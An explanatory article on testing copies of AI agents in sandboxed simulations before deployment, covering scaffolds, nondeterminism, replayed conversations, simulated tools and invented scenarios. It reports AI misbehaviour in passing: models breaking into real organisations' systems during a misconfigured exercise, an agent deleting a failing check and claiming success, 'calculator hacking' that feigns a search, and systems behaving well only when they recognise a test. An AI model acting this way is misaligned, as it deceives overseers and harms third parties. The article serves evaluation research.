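# Testing a copy of an AI system in a sandboxed simulation before it acts in the real world

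## What it means to test a copy of an AI system in a simulation

Testing a copy of an AI system in a simulation is a way to find out how the system will behave before its behaviour can do damage. Because an AI system is software, the people responsible for it can run a second instance in an imitation of the setting where the original works or will work, record what the copy does, and then decide whether to let the original act. Aircraft engineers do something similar when they test scale models in wind tunnels. Unlike a scale model, a copied program can be identical to the original. The disadvantage is that an AI system may detect that it is being tested, which a scale model cannot do.

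The *original* is the AI system that is acting, or is about to act, in the real world. The *copy*, or clone, is a second running instance of it made for the test. *Deployment* is use in which the system's actions have real effects. A *sandbox* isolates a running program so that it can't affect anything outside, for instance by cutting its network connection and confining it to one folder. A *simulation* imitates the setting in which the original works, including its users, files, tools and services.

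Sandboxes and simulations are often used together, but either can exist without the other. An engineer can put a copy in a bare container, a sealed compartment on a computer with no network and almost no files. The copy can do no harm there, but the engineer learns very little about how it would behave at work, because the container doesn't imitate anything. A simulation can also be convincing without being sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into the computers of invented firms. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One invented firm shared its name with a real website. In four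 runs, a model had trouble reaching the invented target, found the real company instead, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The incidents were rare, occurring in only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. But the realism of the exercise made the problem worse, because practice targets of this kind commonly look real, so the models had little reason to stop when they reached a real one.

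AI researchers often blur the distinction between a sandbox and a simulation. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that in computer security a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may touch, while AI researchers also use the word for simulators, supervised trials and "digital twins", which are virtual models linked by data to a physical thing. These settings support different conclusions, and using one name for all of them obscures this. The paper widens the term to cover the whole monitored experiment. The older, narrower sense is more useful here because it leaves a separate word for the imitation and lets us ask about each separately.

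### A coding agent and its parts

Suppose a company is about to let a coding agent work on its live repositories, which hold its products' source code and the history of every change. The agent will read bug reports, edit files, run commands and submit changes that may reach customers the same day.

Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its *weights*, numbers set by training, determine how likely each possible next piece is. The program picks each piece at random according to those likelihoods, so two runs from the same starting text can diverge. On its own, the model only produces text. The *scaffold*, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it instructions, memory and tools and carrying out its actions. Some writers divide this software in two. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold,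 and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the part that runs the model and handles its requests.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. An engineer might ask Codex to find out why the login page rejects valid passwords. The scaffold puts this request at the end of a prompt that also contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the name of the folder it is working in. The model responds with either a closing message to the engineer or a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format for the scaffold to do something, such as run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds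 of times, until the model produces a closing message. Many models also write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning before an answer or action, which observers can search for signs of what the model is about to do.

The weights alone do not determine the agent's behaviour, because the same model may act quite differently with other instructions or tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. It also distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a run, from the outcome, the state the run leaves behind. A booking agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. This difference matters even more for a coding agent, since its main product, as Bolin notes, is often the code it changes on the machine. Our imagined agent might delete the check that had been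 failing and then report that the login page now works, and someone who read only that last message would have no reason to doubt it.

The scaffold also determines what the agent can affect. Codex's prompt describes the sandbox to the model, but that sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits. If the company had connected a tool for publishing software, an agent being tested inside the Codex sandbox could still publish software.

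### Other tests that resemble this one

The most familiar way to test a coding agent is a fixed benchmark, which is a list of tasks with a set scoring method. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problems reported by users of popular Python projects. An agent passes a task if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that succeeded before. Such a benchmark may well run inside a sandbox. It compares agents on the same work, so the company in the example could use it to choose a supplier. But the company would not learn from the score how the agent would behave with its own access rights, undocumented scripts and hurried engineers.

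Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. For example, a red-teamer might hide an instruction in a bug report to see whether the agent obeys it. Red-teamers can work inside a simulation, but they choose cases for their difficulty, so their successes show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which tests an unreleased model by replaying past conversations, therefore describes its method as a complement to red-teaming.

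In *shadow mode*, the system receives live inputs and computes its answers, but nobody acts on them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a late stage of testing because the inputs are authentic and the risk of side effects is low. The coding agent would read today's bug reports and propose changes that no one adopts. This is close to the ideal test for a system that gives one answer at a time. It works less well for an agent that acts in many steps, because each step depends on the result of the last. If the scaffold blocks the command that submits a change, the agent never sees the result, and its run then differs from what would have happened in deployment. A simulation can supply an imitation of that result and let the run continue.

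Staged release, or canary release, goes further and lets the original act, at first on a small share of the work and with a quick way to undo what it does. The company might begin with one unimportant repository. This provides evidence about the real setting, but the system can also do real damage. Qi and colleagues place these methods in a sequence of rising stakes: replay of known failures, simulation, sandboxed tool use with red-teaming, shadow mode, staged release, and continuous monitoring. Simulation is an early filter in this sequence, and later stages can still reveal its mistakes, provided the company can undo them.

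A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement that lets a firm try out a product on a limited scale under an authority's supervision. It shares little with these methods except the name. Britain's financial regulator has run one, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation, because the arrangement produces approvals, plans and reports but may not involve isolating the system or simulating its surroundings.

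### Before release and before a single action

Developers can test a copy of an AI system in simulation before the system runs in the real world or while it is running. *RAI Digital Twin*, a design guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes both. When the simulation runs alongside the system, it uses current data and can send back a warning before a decision takes effect.

Before release, a company tests a system's habits by running the copy on many simulated tasks to see how often it deletes something it should have kept, or claims to have run checks that it skipped. If no original is in operation yet, the company tests a *candidate model*, a new model being considered for release, which stands in for the version that will later be deployed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations at this stage to run the agent through complete, realistic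 workflows in an environment as close as possible to the one where it will work.

A rehearsal tests one consequential action before the agent takes it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that is about to click "Purchase". A second program first predicts the page that the click would produce, and the agent changes its plan if that page shows an error or an unintended charge. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) formalizes this procedure. At each step, the agent chooses an action *a* and whether to apply it in the real environment, *E*, or in a world model, *W*, a program that predicts the results of actions. If it chooses *W*, the program uses the current state *S* to predict the next state, *W*(*S*, *a*), and the real state remains *S*. If it chooses *E*, the action takes effect. In both cases, the result is added to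 the agent's record. The agent decides when to rehearse in this scheme. A company that did not want to rely on the agent's judgment could require a rehearsal for certain actions, in line with the advice in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* to settle beforehand which decisions need human review before anyone carries them out.

The two uses depend on slightly different assumptions. Suppose the coding agent plans to run a single command that rewrites a repository's history. Engineers can run that command on a duplicate of the repository, check the result, and then let the original agent run the same command. Because the action is already fixed, they don't need to predict what the agent will do, only whether the real repository will respond as the duplicate did. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an equivalent in robotics, a system called ReSkill that develops its program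 in simulation and then runs it unchanged on the robot. If the planned action is instead a fifty-step task, the copy chooses every step in the rehearsal, and the original may choose different ones.

### The inference and its premises

Whether the test covers one task or a thousand, it is valuable because testers can infer from the copy's behavior in the simulation that the original will behave the same way in the world. This inference requires four premises.

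1. The copy responds as the original would respond in the same situation.
2. The simulation presents what deployment will present, in everything that affects behaviour.
3. There are enough runs, and the observers recognise harm when it occurs.
4. The copy does not behave differently because it is in a test.

The first premise can fail even if the copy and the original have identical weights. If the original has months of notes about the company's code and the copy starts with none, they are in practice different agents.

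The second premise requires *fidelity*, the closeness of the test setting to deployment, but not a perfect imitation. The colour of the company's website is unlikely to matter to a coding agent, but a script that publishes every accepted change to customers within a minute may matter a great deal. The difficulty is that testers have to know in advance which details matter. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. Some studies have found that simulation ranks competing robot controllers much as real trials do, but the company needs to know whether an agent is safe, and a correct ranking shows only that it is safer than another.

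The third premise involves both arithmetic and judgement. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed in three consecutive runs about 42% of the time, so a short series of clean runs can occur even when the failure rate is serious. More runs don't help if the observers are looking for the wrong thing, as with the deleted login check.

The fourth premise is arguably part of the second, since a test that the copy can recognise differs from deployment in a way that affects behaviour. It is listed separately because a missing script or too few runs may make the agent look better or worse than it is, whereas a system that behaves well because it recognises the test looks better than it is. This is the core of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that a system with hostile aims would have reason to behave well until its keepers let it out. A system's recognition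 or even suspicion that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*.

Singh and colleagues give a comparable list from an engineering perspective. They hold that test results support a claim about deployment only as far as stated assumptions justify, and they group these assumptions into six categories: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Fidelity and transfer correspond roughly to the first two premises above, and coverage and observability to the third. Governance concerns who may review the evidence and how it enters the decision. No category explicitly covers a system that acts differently because someone is testing it, although transfer could be stretched to include it. They also offer a useful rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, even ten thousand runs in a simulated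 repository give only weak support if the simulation imitates the real repository badly.

The remaining heading, containment, concerns a separate condition, that the test itself must do no harm. This condition determines whether anyone should run the test, but it does not affect whether the inference is sound, because a test that damages something may still yield a correct prediction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by trial and error, treats containment as the one rule that is not optional. An agent in training tries actions that nobody anticipated, and if one of them is pressing a real delete button, the agent may press it thousands of times overnight. The guide therefore requires a sandboxed copy of the website, imitation services behind it, or a mode in which commands have no effect.

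This condition is also in tension with the second premise. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test against the risk it introduces. The company in the example faces the same choice over access keys. If it gives the copy the real keys, the test resembles deployment more closely, but any gap in the sandbox lets a second agent act on the live repositories before anyone has decided to trust the first.

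## What has to be copied

To meet the first premise, the company has to copy more than its coding agent's weights. The agent's behaviour also depends on the arithmetic precision, the software that serves the model, the settings that control random choice, the system prompt (the instructions given at the start of every session), the scaffold, the tools it may use, its stored memories, and its progress on the current task. Leaving any of these out produces a different agent, although the difference may be small.

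The first thing to copy is the model's weights, and a closely related model is not an adequate substitute. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, so tests of GPT-5, released three months earlier, would presumably not have revealed it.

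### Random choice and single runs

A language model gives every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, a raw score *z*. A setting called *temperature*, *T*, determines how these scores become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the program takes the top one. Testers like zero because it seems to make runs repeatable, but if the original works at a higher temperature, a copy at zero may perform quite differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0, so it is hard to predict how much a wrong setting will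 matter.

The first premise means that any given response is as likely from the copy as from the original. The two may still write different responses, because the program draws tokens at random. One run of the copy is a single sample from the distribution they share.

Suppose that on a certain kind of task the agent has a 2% chance of deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code. In 20 independent runs, the company would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the deletion. It would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rehearsing one particular task is even less reliable. If the company ran a perfect copy once before each task, that run would show the deletion in only one in fifty of the cases where the original went on to delete the test. With many runs, the company can estimate roughly how often the deletion will happen over a year, but it can't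 predict whether the original will do it on a given occasion.

Deployed systems vary this much in ordinary use. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a working product-documentation assistant 739 questions, ten times each. The assistant found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For nearly a fifth of the questions, whether a tester saw the copy succeed or fail in a single run would have depended on luck. The runs often diverged at the start, when the assistant decided how many searches to send out at once.

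### Why identical weights can give different answers

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the result can depend on the order of addition. BF16, a 16-bit number format widely used for language models, rounds so coarsely that three numbers are enough to show this. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding the same two numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each sum is rounded back to 1.

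*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, describes how such errors reach the text. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run a model split long sums into parts. The order of addition depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different configuration, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point, so the program chose a different word and continued the answer from that word.

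They tested four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With BF16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve combinations. With a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. Changing the format can also change outputs on identical hardware. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched small models between two 16-bit formats and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts.

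Other customers can affect the result too. Horace He and colleagues argued this in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), they say the same request gets different answers mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size. A copy tested at night on a quiet server may therefore behave differently from the original running at noon. The group also wrote arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and used them to get repeatable output from a small model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates as further causes, so a copy on a newly updated machine could still diverge from the original.

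A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow into a large one. Bjarnason and colleagues show two runs of one model at temperature zero whose reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run then looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

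Even so, rounding is probably not the company's main worry. If the original picks its tokens at random anyway, rounding mostly has the same effect as sampling again, although Yuan and colleagues warn that the hardware can also shift averages over several random runs. A fault that changes the token probabilities themselves is more serious, because extra runs of the copy won't average it out.

### Faults in the serving software

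Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this more serious kind. In August 2025 the company's servers began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to machines configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing was "sticky", a user who had reached the wrong machine once was likely to reach it again, so two customers using the same model could have very different experiences for days.

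A separate misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never have appeared, which put Thai characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. In a third case, engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The rewrite removed an older workaround and exposed a deeper bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, on what the machine had computed just before, and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so an engineer who attached such tools to a copy could have made the fault disappear.

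Anthropic's own tests missed the problems, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In response, the company developed more sensitive tests and committed to running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A clean, correctly configured test server is a problem for a company testing a copy, because it can make the copy perform better than the original.

### Instructions, tools and memory

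A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers three changes the company made in March and April 2026 to the software around its coding agent. Users complained for weeks that the agent had got worse, but the model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before acting. Another added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with that line. Engineers removed parts of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests only after the complaints, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop. A copy whose system prompt is out of date by one sentence may therefore differ measurably from the original.

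Changing the whole scaffold can affect results far more. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold they had written and about 35% in another with more features.

Tool permissions have to match too, because a copy that isn't allowed to submit changes gets an error where the original would have got a confirmation. This can make the copy look safer than the original, but it can also make it look worse, since Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The copy should therefore appear to have the same permissions as the original, with a harmless stand-in receiving its actions.

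The remaining change in Claude Code shows what an agent does without its memory. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and used tools oddly. Anthropic was slow to find the cause, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most of Anthropic's own sessions. The company has since committed to having more of its staff use the exact public version.

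A copy that starts without the original's notes about the company's code could go wrong in similar ways. If the original is thirty steps into a fifty-step task, the copy also needs the transcript so far, including the reasoning, and the half-edited files in the working folder. Without them, it starts the task over and may never reach the decision the company wanted to test.

### Originals that change, crowds of instances and surrogates

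A copy matches the original only at the moment of copying. Suppose the company copies its agent on Monday, and on Tuesday an engineer tells the original that the payment tests fail at random and that it can ignore them. The original saves this as a note. It may then submit changes that break payments, and testing Monday's copy won't reveal this. The problem is worse if the original's weights also change through continued training, because nobody can read a change in weights the way they can read a note. The company can freeze the original's memory for the period the test is meant to cover, or make a new copy before each important action. It must also keep the two memories separate, because if both agents write to one database, the original may read the copy's notes about the test.

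A product's behaviour can drift even without such notes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than they did when a new model replaced it. They caution that system prompt updates and other adjustments during deployment may explain part of this variation.

Testing a single copy can miss problems that arise when many instances of the original are running. An action with a chance of one in ten thousand per run will almost certainly not appear in a hundred runs of a copy. Among 5,000 independent instances of the original doing one task each, the chance that at least one takes the action is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the instances also read each other's messages and build on each other's code, they are no longer independent, and one instance's mistake can affect the others' work. A copy tested alone never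 receives those inputs. Replaying recorded messages to it would help somewhat, but the recorded senders can't react to what the copy does, so the company would have to copy a group to test how the instances behave together.

A *surrogate* is a separate model trained to imitate the original. A company might use one because the original is too expensive to run many times or because its supplier won't release the weights. Even a good surrogate is not a copy. It is trained to match the original on examples that are mostly ordinary work, with perhaps few or none of the rare, harmful acts the test is meant to detect. It can still help the company find mistakes in the test itself before paying to run the real agent.

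### Comparing a copy with a system already in use

If the original is already in use, the company can check its copying directly. It takes tasks the original has done, gives a copy the same starting points, and compares how often each deletes tests, skips checks or asks for help. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4. They took its past conversations, removed the last response, had the same model write a new one, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new and the real responses. The model and the conversations were the same, so apart from sampling error any gap had to come from the test environment. That gap accounted for most of their largest forecasting errors. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one that served users, which they have since corrected. *SimVerity* (2026), a study of whether simulated success carries over to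 physical deployment, likewise treats the model, client and serving software together as the unit it measures.

The comparison has to be between the agents' actions, because their wording will differ anyway. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated answers from one system averaged 0.90 for similarity of meaning but only 0.49 for overlap of wording. The company should also compare two batches of the original's work to see how much they differ by chance.

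A gap beyond that level shows that the copy is missing something but doesn't identify what. Engineers can look for the cause by changing one part at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. A close match is good evidence that the copy is accurate for the kinds of task compared, though two errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If an agent has never been in use, there is nothing to compare its copy with. The company could run the check on the agent's predecessor, which would test the copying procedure but not show whether the new agent depends on a part that the old one didn't.

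## How the simulated setting is built

The second premise requires the simulated setting to match deployment in everything that affects behaviour, but nobody can rebuild a company's whole computing environment for a test. Engineers therefore reuse what they can from records and live systems, and use programs to generate the rest. The reused parts are accurate but cover only what has already happened. Anything else has to be covered by the generated parts, which can be wrong.

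### Replaying recorded use

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes users' past conversations with an older model and has the candidate model answer in its place. Williams and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps.

1. The testers draw user messages from recent conversations, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
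2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the one that serves users. Generating a step afresh like this is called *resampling*.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The testers add any important finds to their list and write a *grader* for each item, which is a set of instructions that a language model uses to recognise that misbehaviour. They then freeze the graders and count how often each misbehaviour occurs.
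5. If the company releases the model, the testers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

In the paper, *X* → *Y* denotes a simulated deployment in which model *X* answers prefixes from conversations with model *Y*. For example, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 uses GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. For a given kind of misbehaviour, *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the share of simulated responses that show it, and is used to forecast *r*(*X*), the share of *X*'s responses that show it in real use. If the graders flag *K* of *N* responses, the forecast is (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1). The extra half keeps the forecast above zero when the graders flag nothing, because the factor by which a forecast of zero missed can't be calculated. When *X* and *Y* are the same model, comparing the forecast with the real rate measures the simulation's own error, as in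 the GPT-5.4 check described earlier.

The testers draw cases at random rather than choosing them as a red-teamer would, so they can use the share of the sample that shows a misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur. They freeze the graders so that they can't change the definition of a misbehaviour after learning how often it occurred.

OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tools. For the kinds involving misalignment, the graders also read the candidate model's chain of thought. The sample left out business customers, outside developers, Codex users and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts are most reliable for the ordinary chats that remain.

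The procedure simulates only one response per conversation. The user's next message was a reply to the old model's answer and may make no sense after a different one, so simulating more turns would require simulating the user as well. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, though they acknowledge that a single turn can't capture how a user and a model adapt to each other. For a coding agent, one response can still be long, since it includes everything the agent does between the engineer's request and its final message.

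Once the infrastructure is built, the testers can reuse the graders and draw new prefixes from ordinary traffic, so wider coverage takes more computing but little extra human work. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also can't contain requests for abilities the old model lacked. For example, if the company's previous agent could only suggest changes, no engineer will have asked it to publish one.

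Replay can run for much longer when the agent can't affect the recorded events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents forecast real events while news articles arrived day by day in their original order. The environment itself offers two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day, and the sandbox hides all articles from later days. A run covers about three months of news and can take thousands of steps. The record stays accurate because the agent's forecasts don't change what happened. A coding agent changes its environment as it works, so for most of its tasks a fixed record soon stops matching that environment.

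### Simulated tools

When the copy runs a command that the old agent never ran, the record contains no reply to it. Connecting the copy to the real tools would supply a reply, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test, because the copy could then leak a real password or damage a real database. Testers could instead reconstruct every outside system as it stood when the old agent ran, but Williams and colleagues consider this infeasible in many cases.

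The simulated setting uses a *tool simulator*, a language model that reads each tool call and writes a reply in place of the real tool. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built an earlier version, ToolEmu (2024), to find risky actions by agents without carrying them out. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) that the simulator's replies are only predictions of what a command would do. If a script named "clean" also deletes the source code, a simulator that wasn't given the script's contents may describe a routine clean-up.

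OpenAI's simulator has four aids that reduce the guesswork:

- **The original run.** If the copy makes the same call as the old agent, the simulator can return the same reply, and for a similar call it can write something close. This also reproduces passing faults, such as a service that was briefly down. It helps less once the candidate takes a path of its own.
- **The codebase as it stood at the time**, in a container, including files that were in the folder but not yet in the repository's history. If a command needs nothing from outside, the simulator runs it there and returns the true output.
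- **A database of past tool calls and replies** from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up a bug report this way but can't close it.

To test whether the simulation looked real, the researchers used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each with simulated tools. A judge built on GPT-5.4 then read the shared prefix and both endings, in random order, and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested separately also helped.

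This is good evidence that the simulated runs look real, though only to that judge. The researchers tried to make the test hard by improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, but a stronger model might still notice something the judge missed. The simulator's replies can also be wrong even when they look realistic. If it confirms a command that the real server would have rejected, everything the copy does afterwards depends on an event that couldn't have happened.

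Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured how serious this can be. They had an agent do tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, with a language model as the simulator generating the game's replies. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real game. When the simulator worked from a plain prompt, the agent appeared to succeed in 97% of tasks, but its actions succeeded in only 3% when replayed. In one case the agent tried to place a box of tissues with the command "put", which the game doesn't support. The simulator reported success and kept its later replies consistent with that mistake, so the run showed no sign of the error.

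The system Trace2Env keeps an explicit record of the simulated world's state. It first condenses recorded runs into a "worldbook" of commands, rules and sample replies. During the test, a model uses the worldbook to propose a reply and any lasting changes to the state, and separate software checks the changes before accepting them. For example, deleting a file may produce no visible output, but the deletion goes into the record, and a later attempt to read the file returns an error. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded in 88% of the simulated tasks and 85% on replay, compared with 93% when it played the real game from the start. In a second game, about science experiments, replay success was only 60%, compared with 85% in the real game. Keeping a record of state helps, but the rules in the worldbook can still be wrong.

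Engineers can also write the imitation as ordinary code, which suits tools that behave in regular ways. *MCP-Persona* (2026) does this for personal applications and compares its imitation of the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. A version based on Lark's documentation alone returned generic error messages, while one that also drew on observations of the real tools reproduced Lark's specific error codes. This difference matters because an agent often reads the error to decide what to try next. The drawback is the labour of exploring and imitating each tool separately.

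### Invented workplaces

No record shows how an agent would act in a situation it has never faced. If a company wants to know whether its agent would hide a security flaw to protect a colleague, someone has to invent the flaw and the colleague for the simulation.

Much of this work builds on Petri, Anthropic's automated testing program. One language model, the *auditor*, starts from a written scenario and improvises the users' messages and the tools' replies, while another scores the finished transcript. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses Petri to simulate a coding assistant deployed inside Anthropic. The researchers had found that the public version of Petri often produced unrealistic runs, so they intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to rebuild its tools and its way of managing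 long conversations. The colleagues and their requests are fictional, but the scaffold closely resembles the one the model normally works in. One scenario can branch into several conversations, and this makes results harder to count because branches with a common beginning aren't independent trials.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) runs the tested model inside an agent harness like the one used in deployment. It also gives the auditor more compute for each move, so the auditor can draft several versions and get feedback from another instance of the tested model. The auditor can then discard an implausible message before the copy being tested reads it.

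The simulated surroundings need as much care as the conversation. In a scenario about fraud, a carelessly generated folder might contain only hints of fraud. To prevent this, *ANCHOR* (2026) has the auditor first extract only the ordinary facts of the job, such as the person's role, industry and daily tools. Another model, which sees those facts but not the plot, then writes the vendor emails, expense reports and meeting notes. *ANCHOR* also generates working imitations of company databases and file servers. With these additions, its composite score for harm and risk rose from 82.1 to 85.9, so agents behaved slightly worse in the more detailed setting.

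Testers can also start a simulated scenario with a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) opens each test with a harmless public coding session and lets the auditor continue from there. Anthropic did something similar for its Mythos 5 model with selected sessions from its own staff. The opening contains the typing errors and abandoned ideas of actual work, which an auditor would find hard to invent. The tool replies in it also came from real tools, so only later replies need to be invented.

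Inventing scenarios takes little time compared with waiting for rare events to happen. As with red-teaming, though, the results don't show how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. If the agent hides the flaw in 12 of 100 runs, the company would still need to know how often such a situation arises to estimate how many times a year the agent would hide one.

Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *CERN for AI*, propose simulating a whole society as a virtual city of "digital citizens", each run by a language model, where developers could watch how an AI system affects social life. They base the city on ten theories and methods from fields including sociology, psychology and economics. The proposal is purely theoretical, and they name the unpredictability of real social life as its main difficulty. A company testing a coding agent would gain little from such a city. It would be more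 useful for testing a system that recommends news to millions of people, where the reactions of a population matter much more, but nobody can yet say whether the digital citizens would react as real people do.

### Digital twins of physical sites

An agent that directs machines needs a simulated place as well as simulated software. For a warehouse, engineers can build a digital twin from the floor plan, the machines and the physical rules that govern their movement, then update it with sensor readings as the building changes. An agent that directs forklifts could try a new route on the current layout, including a pallet left in the aisle. The CSIRO design guide discussed earlier applies the same idea to AI systems in operation.

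This kind of twin is expensive because engineers have to measure and equip each site separately. It also leaves out whatever the sensors don't detect, such as a wet floor or the shortcut workers take at the end of a shift. Software is easier to duplicate, and a copied file has exactly the same contents as the original, so the coding agent's company can reproduce a repository more faithfully than any engineer could reproduce a warehouse.

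### Rehearsing a single action

In 2014, Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave small robots a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts the results of an action before the robot takes it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how the engine interrupts the robot's choice of action, simulates every available action and scores the outcomes. The score is a weighted sum covering progress towards the goal, danger to the robot and danger to nearby "humans", played by other robots. The robot then takes the action with the highest score, which could make it leave its route to keep a "human" from falling into a hole.

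In this version the group divided the robot's possible movements into a manageable set and simulated all of them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that a later version, for the humanoid robot Nao, simulated only a sample of the possible movements. The later version's engine ran every few seconds, and according to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) its model of the world included the robot and the robot's own controller, so the humanoid was in effect testing a simulated copy of itself while it worked. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes robots that also simulated what other robots would do.

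A coding agent can write an unlimited number of commands, so no system could test them all in advance. Current systems wait until the agent proposes a command, then test that one. They save the state of the workspace, run the command in isolation, inspect what it did, and either keep the result or restore the saved state.

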